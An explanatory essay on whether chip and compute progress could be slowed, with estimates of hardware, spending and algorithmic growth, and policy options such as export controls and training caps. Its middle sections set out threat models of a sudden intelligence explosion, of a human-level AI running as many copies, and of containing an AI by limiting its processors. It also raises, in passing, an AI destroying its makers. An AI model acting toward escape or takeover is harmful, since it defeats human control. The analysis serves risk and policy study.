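# Whether computing progress could be slowed, and what it would cost

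## What computing progress consists of and what slowing it could mean

Computing progress is the long fall in the cost of getting a computer to do a given job. Some of it comes from hardware, as manufacturers learn to make chips that do more arithmetic for the same money. The rest comes from algorithms, the methods that programs follow, as researchers find ones that reach the same result with less arithmetic. Governments and companies have spent about sixty years trying to speed both up. A few writers, most of them worried about artificial intelligence, have asked whether anyone could deliberately slow this progress and whether doing so would be worth the loss.

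If chips had improved at half their actual rate since 1965, the best chips of 2026 would be roughly as good as the real ones of the mid-1990s. They could power a desktop computer and run an early web browser, but would be far too weak for a smartphone or for a chatbot trained on a good part of the internet. Billions of people would lack things they now use every day. But nobody could yet build the AI systems that people now worry about losing control of, and researchers would have decades more to prepare for them, though it is unclear how much progress they would make without such systems to study.

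### Transistors, fabs and Moore's law

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon with many transistors wired together on it. A large modern chip has tens of billions of them. Factories called fabs make chips by printing circuit patterns with light onto a disc of silicon (a wafer), building up the circuits layer by layer, and cutting the wafer into chips. A finer pattern fits more transistors on the same wafer.

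Gordon Moore ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965, when the industry was about five years old. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five data points for the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, and extended it by a decade. The number had been doubling every year, so he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, Moore (1965) expected this to lead to home computers and "personal portable communications equipment".

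Moore thought the original forecast could be met with existing methods, without making components smaller, on chips the size of a small pizza (Flamm, 2004, *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*). In practice, bigger chips accounted for only part of the growth. In 1975, Moore estimated that the number of components per chip had grown by a factor of roughly 65,000 since about 1960, and attributed a factor of 32 to denser components, 20 to bigger chips, and about 100 to "cleverness" in design. The room for further gains from design was running out, so Moore cut the forecast to a doubling every two years, which is what most people now mean by Moore's law.

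Memory chips then exceeded that rate for a while, quadrupling in capacity every three years, and the press settled on a doubling time of 18 months. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi traces how the phrase's meaning also changed, from the number of components on a chip in 1965, to the power of a processor around 1990, to the amount of computing that a fixed sum could buy later in that decade. He argues that the popular versions never fitted the data well.

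The drift matters here because it runs together four quantities that a slowdown could affect differently:

- *Transistor count*: how many switches fit on a chip.
- *Speed*: how many times a second they can switch, usually given as the clock rate.
- *Energy use*: how much electricity each operation takes.
- *Price-performance*: how much computation a given sum of money buys.

For about three decades all four improved together, so hardly anyone needed to keep them apart.

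### Why chips stopped getting faster

They improved together because of a regularity that engineers call Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2018) gives the standard version. A transistor made 30% shorter in each direction takes up half the area and draws half the power. It also switches in 30% less time, which allows a clock rate about 40% higher. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors and run faster without drawing more power.

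The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) notes that the power drawn per unit of chip area kept rising even in the good years of Dennard scaling, partly because manufacturers held supply voltages at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s. The scaling ended because voltage had to fall in step with transistor size, and by the early 2000s engineers could not lower it much further without the transistors leaking current while switched off. Clock rates stalled around 2003–04 because faster chips ran too hot to cool at a reasonable price. The council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that power had become the limit on computing performance.

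The effect on ordinary processors was large. Flamm measured Intel's desktop chips on standard test programs and found that their performance on everyday (integer) tasks grew by about 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, about a third a year from 2000 to 2004, and 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. Transistors kept getting smaller throughout.

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more processors, or cores, on each chip. More cores only help if programmers can divide the work among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make it more than ten times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Training a neural network divides very well because it consists mostly of huge numbers of multiplications that can be done at the same time, so the end of Dennard scaling held back AI far less than it held back word processors.

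### How fast transistors got cheaper

Moore's law describes how many transistors fit on a chip. Flamm, an economist, relates this to cost by multiplying the cost of processing each unit of silicon area by the area a transistor takes up. For decades the processing cost per unit of area barely rose, because the industry eventually offset increases by moving to bigger wafers. The area per transistor halved with each new generation of manufacturing technology. Until the mid-1990s a new generation arrived every three years, which cut the cost of a transistor by 21% a year. The industry then moved to a two-year cycle, and the cost fell by almost 30% a year. Flamm therefore puts the decline at 20 to 30% a year for as long as the pattern held.

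(The switch to two years is interesting in its own right. An American research consortium, SEMATECH, sponsored a shared industry roadmap in the early 1990s with the aim of speeding things up, and it apparently worked for over a decade. At least in one direction, then, people have changed the pace of Moore's law by deciding to.)

Both halves of the identity later got worse. The next wafer size, 450 mm, never arrived. Intel kept to its two-year cycle until 2014, then expected the next generation to take about four years. Nvidia and AMD, which design graphics chips and pay others to make them, complained that transistors were no longer getting cheaper, skipped a generation, and waited five years for the next. Prices also fell more slowly. From 2011 to 2016, memory chip prices fell at half their historical rate or less. The official US price index for microprocessors, which had been dropping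 by nearly 50% a year around 2000, fell by 3% a year between 2011 and 2015.

Intel's figures are the main evidence against a slowdown, but they are inconsistent. A chart the company showed investors in 2012 had the cost of a transistor falling by about 30% a year in the early 2000s and by about 18% more recently. A 2015 chart put the earlier declines at only 12 to 18% a year, which made the latest ones look like an acceleration. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from counting the transistors on real chips to a theoretical measure of density. Intel may also have been large enough to profit from new generations of technology when smaller buyers could not. Overall, the case for a slowdown in the 2010s looks strong, though the price data include profit margins as well as costs, and a company with few competitors need not pass on its savings.

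Even the slower pace took more and more work to maintain. In *Economics after Moore's Law*, on the blog Soft Machines, physicist Richard Jones cites an estimate that the research effort behind Moore's law grew roughly eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Without that growth, the slowdown would presumably have come sooner.

AI chips have done better than this history might suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, finds that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36 to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The gains were uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (November 2026) gives a slower pace over a longer period, a doubling about every 2.5 years since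 the early 2010s, and attributes it to better chip designs and less precise arithmetic as well as denser transistors. Halving the number of digits that a chip works with roughly doubles its output, but formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so there is little room for further reductions. Energy efficiency has improved by about 40% a year.

### Algorithms and effective compute

AI progress depends on algorithms as well as hardware. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less computation, and it can conveniently be counted as extra hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) defines effective compute as the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods and data. If a new method cuts the computation needed for some result to a third, a developer with an unchanged budget has three times the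 effective compute.

The amount of physical computation is, in turn, the money spent times the computation that each dollar buys. So effective compute is a product of three things, and when quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

$$g_{\text{effective compute}} = g_{\text{spending}} + g_{\text{price-performance}} + g_{\text{algorithms}}$$

(For the sum to be exact, the rates have to be logarithmic. One can equally multiply the yearly growth factors.)

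Two of the three terms are fairly well known. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.49 for price-performance gives 5.2, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year. The spending figure is also consistent with spending at the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Publications* page for the same month lists compute spending as growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

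Estimates of the algorithmic term vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year. After removing the part due to cheaper hardware, they put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. That figure measures the cost of running models, which may not change at the same rate as the cost of training them. Epoch AI's best guess for training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate for a narrower quantity, the rate at which the computation needed to match an *existing* level of capability falls. It seems sensible to try both 3 and 10 and see how much the answer depends on the choice.

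If the rate of hardware improvement halved and nothing else changed, price-performance would double every 3.5 years instead of every 1.7, a gain of 22% a year instead of 49%. The table shows the effect of this slowdown in the present situation and in some others.

| Case | Spending growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute growth per year | The same, with hardware improvement halved | Time to make what was a year's progress |
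|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI, lower algorithmic estimate | 3.5× | 3× | 15.6× | 12.8× | 12.9 months |
| Frontier AI, higher algorithmic estimate | 3.5× | 10× | 52× | 43× | 12.6 months |
| Frontier AI at the spending growth of big cloud firms | 1.7× | 3× | 7.6× | 6.2× | 13.3 months |
| AI with flat spending | 1× | 3× | 4.5× | 3.7× | 13.8 months |
| Flat spending, no better algorithms | 1× | 1× | 1.5× | 1.2× | 24 months |

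The first two rows suggest that slowing chip technology would do little to slow AI. Halving the pace of hardware improvement lowers the growth rate of effective compute by only 5 to 7%, so a year's progress takes a few weeks longer. Most of the growth in physical compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI similarly attributes the growth in training compute to using more chips (1.69-fold a year), training for longer (1.53-fold) and faster chips (1.41-fold), with faster chips accounting for about a quarter of the total.

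The third and fourth rows are included because spending cannot keep growing this fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The big cloud companies were raising theirs by about 70% a year, well below the growth rate of the leading labs. The labs have grown faster by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, and that share cannot exceed 100%. Once that share stops rising, hardware improvement accounts for more of the growth, so slowing it has more effect, though still not a dramatic one as long as algorithms improve threefold a year. Halving the speed of hardware improvement halves the speed of progress only in the last row, where someone runs the same kind of software on the same budget. Plenty of ordinary computing is closer to that row than to the first.

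The three terms affect one another, so slowing one may not leave the others unchanged, as the table assumes. Some of the best algorithmic ideas reach their full benefit only at scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. If slower chips meant smaller training runs, some of the measured algorithmic progress would be lost too, and the table would understate the effect. Spending could rise if companies bought more chips to make up for worse ones, or fall if they decided that the products no longer justified the bill. Nobody has a good estimate of either response, so the table is a first approximation.

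### Three policies that are easy to confuse

The idea of deliberately slowing computing predates the current AI boom. In a 2000 magazine essay, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called for people to give up technologies too dangerous to develop, including advanced robotics. Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, later proposed restricting computer hardware to delay AI. *Slowing Moore's Law* (Gwern, 2012) argued that such restrictions would best be applied at the small number of advanced chip fabs.

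"Restricting hardware" can mean several things, however. A government could slow the *improvement* of chips, for example by withdrawing research subsidies or forbidding new generations of manufacturing equipment. It could let chips improve but limit the *number* that fabs may produce. Or it could limit only their *use*, with a compute cap on how much computation a developer may put into training or running an AI model. Existing rules do some of each. As Epoch AI describes them, American export controls limit how many advanced AI chips Chinese companies can get, and also hold back the improvement of China's own chips by restricting chipmaking machines. Several governments also mildly restrict use by placing extra duties on developers whose models pass a compute threshold.

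Each policy limits a different term of the identity, and growth can continue through the others. Slowing chip improvement would not stop a rich company from buying more chips. A limit on the number of chips would become less effective as chips improve. The performance of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, and at that rate, fabs that never raised their yearly output would ship ten times as much computing power five years later. Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap on training compute. If they tripled efficiency each year, a developer who stayed at the cap would have 27 times the effective compute after three years, or probably somewhat less, because many of the gains depend on scale. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold effective compute constant.

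Each kind of slowdown would also affect different people. Phones, cars, hospital scanners and AI data centres all depend on the same manufacturing advances, so slower improvement would affect all of them. A limit on the number of chips could apply to AI chips alone, but these compete with phones and games consoles for memory, and limiting a shared component would raise prices for everyone. A cap on the largest training runs would restrict only a handful of companies.

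## Why slower hardware might make AI safer, and why it might not

On current trends, halving the pace of chip improvement would make each year's worth of frontier AI progress take only a few weeks longer, so delay alone is a weak reason to slow chips. An older argument concerns how much spare computing power would be available when someone worked out how to build human-level AI.

### The argument from spare hardware

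Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, a paper for a philosophy conference in Munich, began with a forecast that several AI researchers had made. Within a few decades, cheap computers will exceed the processing power of the human brain. Once they do, somebody will probably write human-level software for them within another twenty years. So human-level AI should exist before 2060. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the talk, explains what the two made of this. (A "singularity" here is an intelligence explosion, the runaway form of recursive self-improvement.)

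The second step is the weak one, because having a faster computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it. Shulman and Sandberg looked for evidence that better hardware had improved AI, and found a real but often weak link. Better hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing. But since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, while machine intelligence hadn't risen nearly as much. Perhaps AI depends on rare insights that have to come one after another, in which case ten thousand researchers probably can't do in one year what a thousand could do in ten.

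The argument then splits into two cases.

Suppose hardware is the bottleneck, so researchers know roughly what to build but don't yet have a big enough machine. The first human-level AI then appears as soon as the richest project can afford to run it, and it uses nearly all of that project's computing power. Nobody can start a thousand copies, because the computers for them don't exist. At first, the number of AIs can grow only about as fast as hardware improves.

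If software is the bottleneck, chips become powerful enough to run the AI and go on improving for years while researchers search for the missing ideas. When the researchers find those ideas, they have far more computing power than one AI needs, a surplus called a hardware overhang. They can immediately run many copies of the AI, or much faster ones, and set them to work on improving AI. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) describe an extreme version, in which the copies soon outnumber humanity and think thousands or millions of times faster.

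So AI should arrive gradually if it comes early and suddenly if it comes late. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently that it would arrive both late and smoothly. He considered a sudden arrival more dangerous because most societies would be unprepared after decades of disappointment, there would be little time to make the AIs safe, and whoever was ahead would be tempted to cut corners.

He suggested that researchers could try to remove the software bottleneck early, though he expected this to be very hard. They could also work on brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), where he hoped hardware would be the limit. Or people could build institutions in advance to cope with a late surprise, perhaps even including "deliberate slowing of Moore's law". He was not hopeful about this last idea and asked who would want to do it. Fast computers are popular, but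 timing is a more basic problem. On his account, slowing chips is most useful after decades of little progress in AI, when hardly anyone would see a reason to do it.

The second case also depends on software suddenly becoming able to use spare hardware that it couldn't use before. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group discussion, pointed out that overhang can't by itself explain a sudden takeoff, because that change in software also needs an explanation. If AI improves gradually, half-good systems will be worth running too, and companies will have bought up much of the spare hardware long before anyone builds human-level AI.

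### Counting the copies

A small example shows how much slower chips could change. Suppose that running one human-level AI takes 32 times as much computing as the largest AI project can afford in year 0. The project's budget never changes, and training is free. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every $D$ years, then in year $t$ the project can run

$$\text{copies} = \frac{2^{t/D}}{32}$$

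provided that somebody has written the software. With a doubling time of two years, the hardware is good enough in year 10. With a doubling time of four, it is good enough in year 20.

| Software ready in | Hardware doubles every 2 years | Hardware doubles every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | First AI in year 10, 1 copy | First AI in year 20, 1 copy |
| Year 15 | First AI in year 15, about 6 copies | First AI in year 20, 1 copy |
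| Year 30 | First AI in year 30, 1,024 copies | First AI in year 30, about 6 copies |

In the top row, where hardware is the limit, slowing it delays the arrival by ten years but makes it no less sudden. In the bottom row, where software is the limit, slowing hardware causes no delay but cuts the number of copies by over 99%. The middle row shows some delay and some reduction in copies.

The bottom row probably makes the slow world look safer than it would be. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so slower chips should delay the software as well. If the software arrived in year 40 instead of year 30, the project would have gained ten years but could run 32 copies instead of 6. The assumption of a fixed budget matters even more, because a company that had just built a human-level AI could presumably raise a hundred times as much money, and would then have hundreds of copies in the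 slow world as soon as it could get the chips. Slowing Moore's law reduces the overhang from cheap hardware but not the overhang from unspent money.

Chess provides a real case to set beside the invented one. In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang*, found that the modern chess program Stockfish plays at Deep Blue's level on an ordinary PC from 1994. So the hardware for champion-level chess was sitting on people's desks three years before the match, and the software was missing. Old machines, then, offer no permanent protection against new ideas. (Neural-network chess programs scale down to slow computers less well, hippke found, which suggests that the lesson applies less to the kind of AI that companies now build.)

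### Bostrom's wider case, and two replies

In chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether people should welcome advances in computer hardware, and tentatively concluded that they shouldn't. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for the same reading group, summarises his reasons:

- Better hardware brings powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control it.
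- Developers can use computing power in place of insight. They can try huge numbers of possibilities and keep whatever works, and so may end up with a capable system that nobody understands.
- The overhang will probably be larger. People will have less time to react, and an AI that needs fewer processors will be harder to contain by limiting its access to them.
- Small projects can afford to compete, and Bostrom expected them to be less careful than big ones.

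He saw some advantage in a fast takeoff, since one project might get so far ahead that it would have no rivals left to fight. He also doubted that anyone could do much about the rate of hardware progress.

Bostrom's conclusion rests on the principle that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them, which he calls differential technological development. The order of inventions may matter a great deal even if humanity will eventually invent everything it can. The principle is hard to apply to chips because they are useful for both dangerous and protective work. Bostrom treated them as mostly dangerous because he expected that building a superhuman AI would take a lot of experiment, while the control problem, keeping the AI to its makers' intentions, would need foresight and theory, with little room for trial and error. If so, slower computers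 would hold back the dangerous work more than the protective work.

Bostrom's argument for slower hardware also assumes that waiting is fairly safe. He distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in some condition, from step risks, which come with making a particular transition. An asteroid strike is a state risk, while the creation of superintelligence may be mostly a step risk. If today's state risks are low and preparation lowers the step risk, a slower approach is better.

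The reading-group notes record two objections by Kenzi Amodei. Her first is that waiting may be more dangerous than Bostrom thinks. Astronomers can detect about $10^{22}$ stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation around any of them, so at least one step between a bare star and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, something usually destroys civilisations at about humanity's stage. Runaway AI is an unlikely cause, since an AI that took over its planet and expanded through space would be as visible as a civilisation that spread the same way. The more likely cause is some other danger, possibly an unknown one, that would arrive before AI does.

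The absence of visible alien civilisations is weak evidence for this. The hard step may well be behind us (the origin of life, for example), and other participants pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without going on to colonise the galaxy. The practical objection, which doesn't depend on astronomy, is that wars and pandemics would still threaten people during a delay. To reduce overall risk, a slowdown has to remove more AI risk than the extra years add from everything else.

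Amodei's second objection is to Bostrom's claim that hardware was already good enough for most of what helps people communicate and deliberate. She argues that people in the 1800s probably thought they had plenty of machines, and people in the 1960s plenty of computing. Nobody can reliably tell the one correct judgement of this kind from all the mistaken ones.

Developments since then give her view some support. At the long-run rate of improvement in AI chips, a training run that costs $1 billion today would have cost nearly $30 billion on 2014 hardware, making today's chatbots close to unaffordable. Many people find these chatbots useful for communicating and deliberating, though they are also the technology that Bostrom wanted more time to prepare for.

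### Capping AI while chips improve

Slower chips shrink an overhang. A limit on AI training does the opposite if chips keep getting better in the meantime.

Suppose governments freeze the size of the largest training runs for five years and then lift the freeze. If price-performance grows by 49% a year, as it has recently, the same budget will buy 7.3 times as much computing at the end as at the start. If the same hardware gains take twice as long, it will buy 2.7 times as much. Fabs will also have made more chips, which raises the total in both cases. Better algorithms weaken any fixed cap and could matter more than the price or number of chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it could grow by a factor of up to 243 over the five years.

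The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has this problem in an extreme form. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030, when the project thinks it would otherwise arrive, to 2040. According to Forethought's critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the plan would pause software progress from about 2030 but let the world's stock of computing grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought agrees that the extra computing could help make AI safer, but warns that if the deal collapsed, an intelligence explosion would have up to ten thousand times as much hardware to run on.

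In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to work out when such a pause would help. Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. The AI Futures Project estimated both numbers by judgement. Computing power also doubles every six months in the model, whether or not the lab is using it for research.

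Gan considers the case least favorable to a pause, in which safety research achieves nothing. A lab that pauses for a year at the beginning spends longer with its first model, which isn't very dangerous. It then resumes with four times the computing power and passes more quickly through the later levels, where every month is dangerous. The faster passage reduces risk by more than the longer wait adds, so the chance of catastrophe falls by about 4.7 percentage points. If the pause starts after about month 13, the model in use during the wait is dangerous enough that pausing raises the chance of catastrophe instead.

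In this model, the overhang after an early pause makes things safer because Gan explicitly assumes that the danger of moving from one level to the next doesn't depend on how fast the lab does it. People who fear an overhang expect a rushed step to be more dangerous than the same step taken slowly, because there is less time to notice that something has gone wrong. Gan acknowledges that if risk rises more than in proportion to speed, catching up after a pause could add danger. The model doesn't establish which assumption is correct.

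In the same scenario, a lab that starts a year late can also keep to its original pace of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and give the rest to safety research. Whether that happens depends on the lab or whoever regulates it, and on nobody cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper about pauses between rival countries, calculates that a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of a pause would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Two years into the pause, when both sides have sixteen times the computing power, the follower would need only 5.7 months.

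All of this assumes that technologies catch up after a pause, and history offers little support for that. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examines several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something external halted a technology, its main input kept improving, and the technology then leapt back towards its old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. It stalled with the Second World War while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and rose sharply from 1963, when somebody put a jet engine in a car, but it didn't quite return to the old trend. Optical cables also stalled and then leapt, but the cause of the stall was internal to the technology, as the next generation needed three design changes at once.

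A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* reported a better candidate. Naval tonnage figures seem to show an overhang for the American navy between the world wars, and maybe for the Italian navy, but not for those of the other great powers.

AI Impacts gives plausible reasons why examples are scarce. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors leave a banned field, and so do talented people, who are slow to return. A ban on a technology also reduces demand for its inputs, so they improve more slowly.

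The last reason seems to me the strongest for AI. AI developers are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so a serious limit on training would remove much of the reason to design better ones, and a cap on AI would also partly slow hardware progress. I would not rely too heavily on the missing precedents, though. Few technologies have an input whose price falls by about a third each year, as the price of AI computing recently has, so few of those graphs could have shown a large overhang even if the theory is right.

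### Overhang as a reason to hurry

Some people have drawn the opposite lesson from Shulman and Sandberg's argument. They reason that if the transition to advanced AI is gentler when it comes early, developers should advance AI as fast as possible, so that the best systems always need a large share of the world's computers and no surplus of computing power builds up. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for moving quickly.

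Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the development of superhuman AI, answer this in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*. They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needs much of the world's computing power might still be clever enough to find far better algorithms and chip designs, making it possible to run a thousand faster successors. They think there is plenty of room for such gains because a human runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, while a modern data centre uses as much as a small city.

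They also point out that training an AI can take far more computing than running it, so once training ends, the developer has enough hardware to run many copies. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token, or fragment of a word, that it learns from. Running it takes about two per token. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same chips could generate about 90 trillion tokens, or some ten million a second. That is enough for a million copies, each generating ten tokens a second. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so a hundred thousand copies may be more realistic, and models that reason at length get less done per token.

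Slower chips don't help much with this kind of overhang. A developer who wants to train the same model in the same 100 days will buy more chips, and can then run just as many copies. Only a longer training run on less total computing power would reduce the number of copies.

Yudkowsky and Soares's last argument is that no one learns how to make AI safe from a series of ever smarter AIs, because developers grow these systems through training and don't design what they care about. This is more open to dispute, since researchers do learn things from each new model. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that Altman went on to seek vastly more computing hardware, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of overhang. That is a fair point about Altman, but it doesn't affect the overhang argument itself. Anyone who sincerely wants to avoid a surplus of hardware could either build advanced AI sooner or make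 chips improve more slowly, and only slowing chips avoids bringing dangerous AI closer.

### What deep learning has changed

Shulman and Sandberg wrote just before deep learning, the training of large neural networks, took over the field. Hardware has since turned out to matter more than their evidence suggested. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that research on how performance improves with scale has given firmer support to the old idea that computing power drives AI breakthroughs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, with bigger runs yielding better models.

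This makes their puzzle about a billionfold increase in hardware look different, because hardly anyone had been using that hardware for AI. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, developers of frontier models once needed to rent only small amounts of computing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimates that the computing used to train the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2, released in 2019, and early 2025. Better price-performance accounts for a factor of about five over those six years, and higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 2,000. So there was an overhang, and companies used it up over several years as each improvement led them to pay for the next. The reading-group participant who doubted the sudden jump has so far been right.

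Much less spare computing power is left now. Epoch AI describes how developers who want to grow further have to build data centres and pay for more chipmaking capacity. A lab with a great new idea could outbid others for existing AI chips and perhaps expand several-fold, but it would not find a thousand times its present computing power unused. The world therefore looks closer to the top row of the table above than to the bottom one. If so, slower chips would mostly delay AI rather than make its arrival more gradual, and the delay would be short because spending and algorithms are advancing so quickly.

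Treating hardware and software as strict alternatives has held up less well, because developers can partly replace one with the other. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts that a shortage of computing would push more investment into algorithms. Developers also keep finding ways to improve models they have already trained. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, including these gains and better training methods, AI has been improving as if training computation were growing more than 30-fold a year. Such improvements can spread quickly across existing chips, so a sudden jump remains possible even without idle hardware, particularly if AI systems can speed up the search for algorithms on their own.

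Bostrom's list also has a mixed record. He was right that abundant computing would reward brute force over understanding, since developers can train systems whose inner workings they can't explain. It is less clear whether slower chips would have led them to more transparent systems or just to the same methods some years later. His worry about small projects looks weaker at the frontier, because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, though cheaper hardware and better algorithms let others reach the same capabilities later.

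The premise about safety research has held up worst. Bostrom expected this research to be mainly theoretical, so slower computers would barely hold it back. Much of it is now experimental. Researchers test how trained models behave, examine what happens inside them, and try ways to change what they do. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety researchers compete with everyone else for the same chips, and a lab's safety work can benefit from the computing that accumulates during a pause. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that today's models make such work far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, a hardware slowdown would give safety researchers more years but worse tools. Nobody has measured how much a year of their work reduces risk with either the better or the worse tools.

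## How chipmaking could be slowed

Moore's law has lasted because companies spent more on research each decade, planned new generations of technology together, and paid for ever more expensive fabs. A government that wanted to slow progress in chipmaking could curb any of these activities, though it could curb some much sooner than others.

### What keeps Moore's law going

The research effort is the best measured. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, added up what 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers spent on research. They divided the total by the wage of highly skilled workers to get an "effective" number of researchers, and then split progress into two factors:

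$$\text{growth rate of chip density} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over that period, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years. Counting different parts of the industry's spending gives factors between 8 and 26.

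Suppose the industry kept its researchers but stopped adding to them. If each doubling goes on making the next one harder by the same proportion, each will take about 15% longer than the last. Starting from the old two-year pace, chips would get through slightly less than four doublings in ten years instead of five, so a freeze on research is a gentle brake. Dismissing half the researchers would be a much harsher one, since the formula implies that the doubling time would go straight from two years to four. (That is probably an overestimate. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may duplicate one another's work, in which case losing half of them would cost less than half the progress.)

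A new generation of chips also needs machines from many suppliers to be ready at the same time. The Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project*, a blog post, describes how the industry's shared roadmap gave suppliers detailed targets for each part of the manufacturing process. Progress also depended on design software. When engineers drew circuits by hand, doubling the number of transistors took twice as many engineers, and the post estimates that without better software, chips would have stalled in the early 1980s at about 150,000 transistors. A government could no longer take the roadmap away, because the industry published the last edition in 2016. So few companies remain at the leading edge that they can presumably plan directly with their suppliers.

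Under a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a fab doubles every four years, but actual costs have risen more slowly. *Slowing Moore's Law* gives the cost of a fab as $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. In July 2026 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, promised another $100 billion for at least four fabs and some packaging plants in Arizona (James 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). That is at most $25 billion per fab, which implies a doubling about every seven years since 1998. Under Rock's law, a fab would now cost about $200 billion.

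By 2020, customers for the newest generation of chips were paying for speed and lower power consumption, and no longer for cheaper transistors. The Shape of Code reproduces estimates that a finished wafer cost $1,650 with 2004 technology and about $17,000 with 2020 technology. Over the same period, the price of a chip with a fixed number of transistors fell from $2,433 to $238, but it had already reached $233 one generation earlier.

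In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern (2012) thought that rising costs might soon stop companies from building new fabs, and quoted an analyst who expected Moore's law to stop driving mass production in 2014. AI has since brought in more than enough money to build them. TSMC (2026) reports capital spending of $40.9 billion in 2025, when its operating profit was 50.8% of sales. It then raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, of which 70 to 80% will go to leading-edge technology (van Gerven, 2026). Costs alone are unlikely to end Moore's law while customers pay this much.

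### The companies and the governments over them

Very few companies can do the hardest steps in making an AI chip. Fabs print the finest patterns on a wafer with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which cost well over $100 million each. Separate memory fabs make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep an AI processor busy. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory into one unit.

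| Step | Main companies in 2026 | Governments with most authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | 3: Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany |
| EUV lithography machines | 1: ASML | Netherlands, with key parts from Germany and the United States |
| Leading-edge processor fabs | 3: TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
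| Advanced packaging for AI chips | 1 dominant: TSMC | Taiwan |

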